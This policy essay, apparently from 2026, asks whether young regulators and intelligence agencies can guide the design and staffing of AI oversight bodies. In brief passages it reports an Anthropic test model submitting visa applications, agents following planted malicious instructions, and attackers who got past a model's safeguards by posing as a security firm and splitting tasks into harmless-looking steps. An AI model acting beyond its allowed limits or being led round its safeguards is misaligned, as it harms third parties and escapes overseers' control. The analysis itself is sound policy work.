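None of the three older bodies started from nothing. Congress wanted the Commerce Department to use what it already had, so the department set up the Airways Division inside the Lighthouse Service, which had long maintained lights in remote places (Lighthouse Service Bulletin's *Airways Division* (1927)). The Post Office had already lit the main route across the continent. By June 1927 the country had 4,121 miles of lighted airway, almost half of it from the Post Office.

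The AEC's regulators inherited even more. The isotope office at Oak Ridge had been running since 1946, and the new division could borrow specialists in meteorology, earthquakes and medicine from elsewhere in the commission. A long-standing expert committee on reactor safety also reviewed applications, so more people examined a reactor than the 14 or 15 hazard reviewers counted in the table. The government also still owned the nuclear fuel, which gave the AEC leverage over any company that wanted to run a reactor.

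The CFPB took over staff and powers from existing bank regulators, and it gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than through an annual vote in Congress. This helps explain how it had nearly 1,000 employees so soon after it opened.

AISI also had a predecessor, a taskforce that the British government had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million, and several of AISI's senior people came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But no department had spent the previous decade running frontier models, as the AEC had with reactors. The companies had the knowledge, the models and most of the computing power.

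A new AI body with so little to inherit should have fewer staff than an agency of the same age that absorbed an existing service. That reasonably excuses its small size, but it shouldn't reassure anyone worried about the risk, because the AI body has to buy or build what the Atomic Energy Commission could borrow from elsewhere in its own organization.

### When the hazard grows faster than the agency

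Comparing regulators at the same age may be misleading. If AI changes as much in one year as aircraft did in ten, a three-year-old AI body faces problems like those that the Aeronautics Branch's successors met only in the 1950s.

Early aviation also changed quickly, which weakens this objection. The number of airline passengers grew nearly 20-fold between 1927 and 1929, while the branch's staff grew less than sixfold. The branch also handled new products at a faster rate than any AI body does. It certified its first aircraft design in March 1927 (FAA's *William P MacCracken Jr*) and had certified well over 100 by the middle of 1929, or more than three a month. The speed of AI model releases is therefore less of a problem for a comparison with the FAA's early years than for one with today's FAA or NRC.

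The objection is stronger when it concerns the size of a possible disaster. An airliner in 1929 carried about a dozen people, so a regulator who approved a bad design would learn of the mistake from a crash that killed at most that many. The worst case grew slowly over the following decades as aircraft got bigger. The worst case from an AI model may grow with each release, but nobody knows how quickly, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration doesn't measure danger.

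One could match regulators by the state of their industry instead of by age. The AEC had 14 hazard reviewers when three private power reactors had permits and none was running. Frontier AI is well past that point, since more than a billion people use AI. Matching this way would compare AISI with the AEC of the 1970s, when reactors were spreading across the country. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the industry's growth had by then substantially increased both the AEC's workload and the time each technical review took.

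The FAA's commercial space office shows that a regulator's age can matter little. Anderson-Samways and colleagues ranked it in the 98th percentile of federal agencies as a precedent for AI, above the FAA as a whole. The office got its licensing powers in 1984, but no company made a licensed launch until 1989. When the office was three years old, it had no licensed launches to oversee, so almost any number of staff would have been enough. Even now it lacks full powers, because since 2004 Congress has largely barred it from regulating the safety of the people on board, on the theory that the industry needs time to learn. The ban now runs until 2028.

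### Normal, but good enough?

Even a perfect match for age would only show that an AI body is normal, and some normal young regulators did their jobs badly.

The Aeronautics Branch paid little attention to enforcement at first, according to the FAA, and could license only aircraft and pilots that crossed state lines. American airlines had 24 fatal accidents in 1929. Unreliable engines and poor weather forecasts were partly to blame. Still, passengers died at a rate that would be unacceptable now, so matching the early branch would be a low standard for an AI body.

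The Bureau of Chemistry had a weak law as well as few staff. In 1909 and 1910 its inspection laboratory examined more than 2,100 drug samples and recommended 115 for prosecution, and comparatively few of those went to court. Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, explain that the bureau was small and found it hard to win cases, so it rewarded companies by certifying products and giving technical advice on how to improve them. They credit this approach with improving many foods, but add that the bureau succeeded only where the industry also stood to gain.

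AISI is in a similar position. It can help a company find a flaw in its safeguards, which the company usually wants to know about. It has much less to offer a company that would lose money by fixing what AISI finds. If AISI's experience is like the bureau's, voluntary testing will work well when a company wants to know about a problem and poorly when fixing it would lose the company money.

The bureau's chief, Harvey Wiley, also lacked full control over his agency. In his bitter memoir, *The History of a Crime Against the Food Law*, Wiley recounts that the president let the Secretary of Agriculture appoint an associate chemist who worked inside the bureau but didn't have to obey its chief. A count of the bureau's staff would not show this problem. Wiley was hardly neutral, though, and Law and Libecap cite evidence that he had favoured some producers over others.

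The AEC is the most interesting case because its official historians do judge whether it had enough reviewers. They call the 15 reviewers of 1960 "small, but adequate for the number of applications received." That means the staff could keep up with applications, which doesn't show that the commission was looking at the right things. On nuclear waste it probably wasn't. In June 1960 H. H. Hess, a geologist who chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee, told the AEC that it was urgent to find permanent disposal sites in suitable rock. The committee wanted a plan for safe disposal before the commission approved the site of any new installation. The AEC replied, with some irritation, that its storage tanks were satisfactory for the time being and that it saw no need for a crash programme, partly because few power reactors were running. The United States still has no permanent site for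 the waste from its power stations.

An AI testing body could likewise evaluate every model on time and neglect a problem that looked distant because few systems yet posed it.

### The agencies missing from the table

The older cases are in the table because their successors are the FAA, NRC and FDA, which makes these cases a poor sample of young regulators in general. Predictions based on their early years have the same selection bias as predictions based on the mature agencies.

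Some regulators lost their powers or were abolished within a few years. After a yellow fever epidemic in 1878, Congress created a National Board of Health and gave it quarantine powers for four years. States resented the board, a rival federal service wanted its work, and in 1883 Congress let the powers lapse. In 1938 Congress created an independent Air Safety Board to investigate crashes, and President Roosevelt abolished it two years later. A comparison of AISI with these two agencies three years after their creation would include one that was close to losing its powers and one that no longer existed.

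They weren't unusual. The political scientist David Lewis calculated in 2002 that about 60% of the federal agencies created since 1946 had disappeared by 1997. Most of those agencies weren't regulators, so the rate for regulators could be quite different, but it would have to be much lower to be negligible.

An agency can be abolished while its work continues. Wiley complained in *The History of a Crime Against the Food Law* that Congress had eliminated the Bureau of Chemistry through a line in an appropriation bill, without a proper debate. The bureau did disappear, but its enforcement staff carried on in 1927 as a separate agency, which took the name Food and Drug Administration in 1930. Congress also disbanded the AEC, and the NRC took over its regulatory work. A forecaster should therefore count an agency as gone only if nobody takes over its work. If Washington closed CAISI but moved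 its tests to the National Security Agency, the country would still have a testing body, perhaps a better-funded one.

Regulators that survive can also shrink. According to the FAA, the Aeronautics Branch's appropriation fell from $10.4 million in 1932 to $5.5 million in 1935. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of the CFPB's roughly 1,700 staff, and Congress cut the ceiling on the agency's funding by almost half.

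### A forecast for AISI

Subject to those warnings, the table shows that regulators grew quickly just after getting their powers and more slowly soon afterwards. The AEC went from two hazard reviewers to 14 in about a year, then added one more by 1960. Aviation staff grew nearly sixfold between the first year and the third, then by 60% over the next seven. The CFPB grew by about 15% between its third year and its tenth. The Bureau of Chemistry's own undated description, probably from around 1920, lists more than 300 technical staff and a budget of over $1.25 million. That budget was about 50% larger than in 1909, but prices had roughly doubled, so it had probably fallen in real terms.

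If AISI followed the same path as aviation regulation or the CFPB from here, it would have between 115 and 160 technical staff in late 2033. That is a much less dramatic change than most people in AI policy expect. The range may already be too low, given the extra money the Treasury promised in October, but it also assumes that AISI survives and that its budget isn't halved.

The larger uncertainty is when to start counting AISI's first years. Those agencies grew quickly after a law gave them something to enforce, and AISI has had no such law. If Parliament made it a regulator next year, the better guide would be the first rows for each agency, where staff multiplied within two or three years. Even then, the new staff might not make it stricter straight away. The Aeronautics Branch gave pilots and operators nearly three months to get used to its first rules before it enforced them. The AEC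 took from July 1955 to February 1957 to turn its proposed radiation standards into a binding regulation (Atomic Energy Commission's *AEC Issues Effective Regulation on Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (1957)), and a frontier AI company might release ten models in those nineteen months.

Young regulators are a better reference class than mature ones for predicting how an AI body will grow, provided that the forecaster counts regulators that no longer exist and says whether the forecast includes a new law. They are also useful to a designer deciding what an AI body should inherit. They are much less useful for estimating how many people it needs. The forecast of 115 to 160 includes the task-based estimate of about 130 auditors only by coincidence, because only the task-based estimate is based on the work of testing models.

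## Are intelligence agencies a better comparison?

Every regulator compared so far gets most of its information from companies that need its approval or must report to it by law. A Chinese AI developer has no such reason to tell the British or American government what it is training, and a criminal using an American model will try to look like an ordinary customer. Intelligence agencies are used to gathering information about people who withhold or disguise what they are doing. They do four jobs that licensing bodies rarely do, and each has a counterpart in AI oversight.

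| Intelligence job | AI task | What a licensing body usually relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find out what others conceal | Track unreleased models and chip stocks abroad | Applications and inspections |
| Follow adversaries who adapt | Detect people who misuse or steal models | Accident reports |
| Warn of rare events from ambiguous signs | Judge when AI is close to a dangerous capability | Failure records and trials |
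| Handle classified material | Run tests whose results would help an attacker | Company files with trade secrets protected |

A government can learn some things about foreign AI developers without spying. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of publicly downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that AI agents built on one of them were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. But a testing body can do this only once a model is public. To learn what a foreign company is still training, or how many smuggled chips it has, a government needs informants, intercepted messages or satellite pictures.

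Responsibility for detecting misuse is harder to divide between companies and intelligence agencies. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers posed as a security firm doing defensive tests and split the work into steps that looked harmless. An intelligence agency might have recognised the group from its earlier attacks, but only Anthropic had the conversations, and a government would need a legal basis to read them.

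Test results can also be sensitive. The Council on Foreign Relations article on a FINRA-style body, co-written by a former chief AI officer of the NSA, warns that an evaluator with early access to every company's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. A drug reviewer's files are also valuable, but mainly to competitors. An AI testing body therefore needs vetted staff and secure computers, whatever else it borrows from intelligence agencies.

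### From public statistics to inside information

Proposals for governments to monitor AI are older than the testing bodies. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments repeatedly measure what AI systems can do, to track changes. If AI hacking tools were improving faster than defensive ones, for example, a government could spend more on cyber defence. They listed early warning among the uses and expected some security monitoring to rely on classified data.

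Their proposal was still closer to a statistics office than to a spy agency. They compared AI measures with inflation figures and traffic counts, and wrote in a footnote that governments should not seek more access to companies' information than an ordinary customer could get. Clark worked at Anthropic, which had an interest in that limit, but the limit was also reasonable when researchers published much of their work. It would leave a large gap in what governments know now that companies' own staff use new models for weeks before customers see them.

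*The Closing Window* (2026) drops the limit. It proposes compulsory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, with legal protection for whistleblowers, because a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It also proposes that governments track AI progress in other countries, but only this tracking is intelligence work. At home, a reporting law would get the same information more reliably than spying, and a regulator could enforce it.

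### Security recruits and a spy chief

Britain's AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. When the government renamed it, it also dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work and added a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. An undated page on the institute's website lists Adam Beaumont as interim director. He was formerly chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications. Two other people signed November's letter to the Prime Minister as directors, so Beaumont may have left the post. The institute's policy and operations teams also include people from the national security community.

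AISI has recruited from the intelligence world, but its senior scientists came from AI companies and universities. It publishes research and gives away some of its testing software rather than adopting the intelligence world's habits of secrecy.

On 4 October President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI that reports to the president and the White House chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026). The appointment means that Clayton now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026).

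The task force's leadership makes it look less like an intelligence operation. Its vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the government's personnel office. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, and his confirmation hearing for the intelligence post was only in July, so the president has arguably chosen a regulator more than an intelligence official.

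The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of models. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Emil Michael of the Pentagon will build a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The warnings would come from the companies, just as the NRC receives reports from plant operators. Stan describes the group's first case as an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, which called for accident investigation more than intelligence work.

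The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. It is instead using existing law to get companies to behave responsibly, according to Gold (2026) in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*. On 3 December it agreed dates with six companies that had signed a voluntary accord in September. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January. The controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

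Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments didn't build their own monitoring, companies would pay for schemes that suited their commercial interests. Companies do choose and pay their auditors, but it is too early to judge whether these audits suit their commercial interests.

Anyone who predicts that American AI oversight will grow out of CAISI should allow for the possibility that security officials will keep the leading role, since the NSA already decides which models the voluntary framework covers. But a task force with a 120-day deadline is weak evidence of what will exist in 2035.

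### A budget for other work

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported a budget of $76.5 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2024, and the Pentagon reported another $29.8 billion for military intelligence. Their requests for 2026 were $81.9 billion and $33.6 billion. CAISI's $10 million is about one ten-thousandth of the combined 2024 total.

That ratio is almost meaningless, because most of the money pays for other missions. The official releases give no breakdown, but the Washington Post published a leaked one for 2013. Of $52.6 billion in the national programme that year, $17.2 billion went on counterterrorism. The agency that runs spy satellites had $10.3 billion. Satellites might help to count foreign data centres, but testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't require them.

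A unit with a single target is a fairer match. The CIA unit that tracked Osama bin Laden had about 40 people in September 2001, the same number as the European AI Office's safety unit has today. But the CIA unit could also draw on intercepts, satellites and foreign partners, which aren't included in its headcount, and the AI Office has nothing comparable. So even the best-matched unit doesn't provide a usable staffing figure for an AI body. Tracking foreign developers would take more people than the roughly 130 in the task-based estimate, but the number can't be estimated from intelligence budgets.

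### Why warnings fail

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought that leaders who don't believe a correct warning, or don't act on it, are usually more to blame than the people who collect information. The evidence is usually ambiguous, so analysts hedge and leaders fall back on what they already think. Reforms help less than people hope, because each has a drawback. For instance, an agency that becomes quicker to warn will raise more false alarms, and its readers will learn to ignore it.

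This problem is severe when the danger is rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI warning office completes 1,000 reviews, five of which concern a real danger. If the office catches 90% of real dangers and wrongly sounds the alarm in 5% of the other cases, it will raise about 50 false alarms and four or five true ones, so only about one alarm in 12 will be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise that share to almost one in three, but an office more reluctant to sound the alarm would probably also miss more real dangers.

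Israel suffered a failure of this kind in October 1973. Its military intelligence saw Egyptian and Syrian forces massing on the borders, but believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight alone. That spring, after similar Egyptian preparations, the chief of staff had ordered a partial mobilisation against the advice of military intelligence. No attack came, which proved the agency right and made its judgement harder to challenge in the autumn, when it took the build-up for an exercise.

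Late on 5 October, a well-placed Egyptian source warned Israel that war would start the next day, towards sunset. The attack began at about two in the afternoon, before most of the reservists could reach the front. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war. A commission of inquiry recommended removing the head of military intelligence.

The mistaken belief resembled the argument that today's AI models are safe because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had settled for a limited attack under cover of anti-aircraft missiles, so Egypt no longer needed the weapons that Israel was watching for. Someone planning to misuse AI might likewise manage with a weaker model and better human help. An AI body that relies on this argument should therefore write down in advance what evidence would change its conclusion, and let outsiders check whether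 that evidence has appeared.

Betts's pessimism is much more justified for foreign developers and human attackers, whose plans can change without leaving a trace, than for a model that officials can test repeatedly.

Betts ended by recommending "tolerance for disaster", meaning that governments should expect some surprises and prepare to survive them. His advice is a reason to keep some of what mature regulators do. A containment building protects the neighbours whether or not anyone predicted the accident, and strong security for model weights works the same way.

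### Baird's commission

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) takes a more hopeful lesson from the history of intelligence. She asks Congress to set up a bipartisan commission that would make its first report within six months. It would consider what capabilities the government needs, what duties AI companies should have, how information should reach regulators, and which international agreements are most urgent, including with China. Baird would require embedded independent reviewers and a government safety review without waiting for the report.

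Baird's precedents are the commissions that rethought American intelligence after the Cold War and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When some in Congress doubted that the CIA still had a purpose, the earlier commission proposed turning the intelligence agencies towards new threats such as terrorism. In 2002 the Markle Foundation, which Baird then led, convened a private task force. Within six months it produced a plan for agencies to move from "need to know" to "need to share". The 9/11 Commission later took up the task force's ideas, and Congress made them law.

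The record is more mixed than Baird suggests. The post-Cold War commission reported in 1996, and al-Qaeda's attack still succeeded five years later, which supports Betts's view as much as the case for commissions. The six-month plan came from a private group, while the 9/11 Commission took about 20 months. Both official commissions dealt mainly with reorganising agencies the government already controlled. An AI commission would have to propose duties for private companies, which can lobby against them.

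Wider sharing also exposed more information to leaks. In 2010 an army intelligence analyst copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a shared government network and gave them to WikiLeaks. If an AI body found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, it would have to decide how many agencies needed the details and how many needed only the conclusion.

Baird's question about information sharing is still a good one for designers. The FTC, the NSA, CAISI and the bank supervisors may each see a different part of the same problem, and none of them is clearly responsible for combining what they know. A commission could settle who should do this before anyone decides whether AI needs a licence.

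### Secrecy without power

The American framework for testing AI models already shows what happens when oversight adopts the secrecy of intelligence agencies. In August the White House withheld the framework's text, the measures it would use and the date when companies would start (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

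The campaign group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for information, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). The government then released 132 pages of records, which Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) describes as only a very partial disclosure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" alone.

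Some secrecy is reasonable, because a company could train its model on published test questions and an attacker could learn from detailed results. But neither reason applies to deadlines, the list of participating companies or a company's right of appeal. A government can protect sensitive information and still publish its procedures, as the NRC does when it publishes its licensing rules but keeps sensitive parts of its security requirements secret.

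Voluntary cooperation between companies and intelligence agencies also has a bad history. From 1945 to 1975, American telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams, without warrants or their customers' knowledge. After a Senate inquiry exposed this and other abuses, Congress set up permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, required court orders for much of the agencies' surveillance inside the country. Committees that meet in private do provide a check, but the public still can't judge whether a particular AI model was safe to release. The public may also want answers about jobs, privacy and inequality, which a body focused on security would probably neglect, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article.

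The security agencies are also customers of AI companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a June memorandum directing them to adopt AI faster. An agency that depends on a company's model has a reason to keep that model available, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had a reason to be lenient with the reactors it was promoting.

Political pressure is a danger in any agency, but intelligence chiefs serve the president especially closely. In May 2025 Clayton's predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council weeks after the council had contradicted the president's claims about a Venezuelan gang. Gabbard's office said the aim was to end the politicisation of intelligence. Whatever the motive, an analyst who might have to report bad news about a favoured AI company would notice the dismissal.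 *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Clayton's task force must also reconcile fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet.

The most important limitation is that an intelligence agency can discover a danger but has no legal power to make a company address it. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police, subpoena and law-enforcement powers. The NSA can label a model "covered" under the June order, but the label puts no duty on the company. When the government wanted Anthropic's models off the market, it used the Commerce Department's export controls.

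### Cyber defence as a middle case

Cyber-defence agencies are a more useful comparison because they combine warnings with practical advice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ but deals openly with companies. In the year to August 2025, it handled 204 attacks it considered nationally significant, up from 89 the year before. Its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is in the Department of Homeland Security, outside the intelligence agencies.

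CISA keeps a public list of software flaws that attackers are known to be using. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix them, usually within weeks, but it can only recommend that companies do the same. An AI body could publish a similar list of methods that defeat models' safeguards, after giving developers time to respond.

The June order already uses this approach. It directed officials to set up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find and confirm software flaws and decide which to fix first (Federal Register). It also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

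A designer would still have to decide how closely to tie such a body to the intelligence agencies. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years because it was useful for spying, and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool that exploited it. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. In May the WannaCry attack used the stolen method on computers without the fix and led English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. An AI testing body inside an intelligence agency would be similarly tempted to keep quiet whenever it found a model with a valuable new way of breaking into computers. The NCSC gets better intelligence by belonging to GCHQ, but a separate agency like CISA can more easily manage the conflict between spying and security.

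CISA's experience also shows how long it can take to add compulsory duties. In 2022 Congress told the agency to require critical-infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, and more than three years later CISA still hadn't finished the rule.

Advice works fairly well in cyber defence because a company that ignores a warning is often the one that gets hacked, whereas the victims of a bioweapon would be other people. A body modelled on the NCSC could therefore do a lot to prevent the theft of model weights, but it would need a regulator's powers to make companies delay a profitable release.
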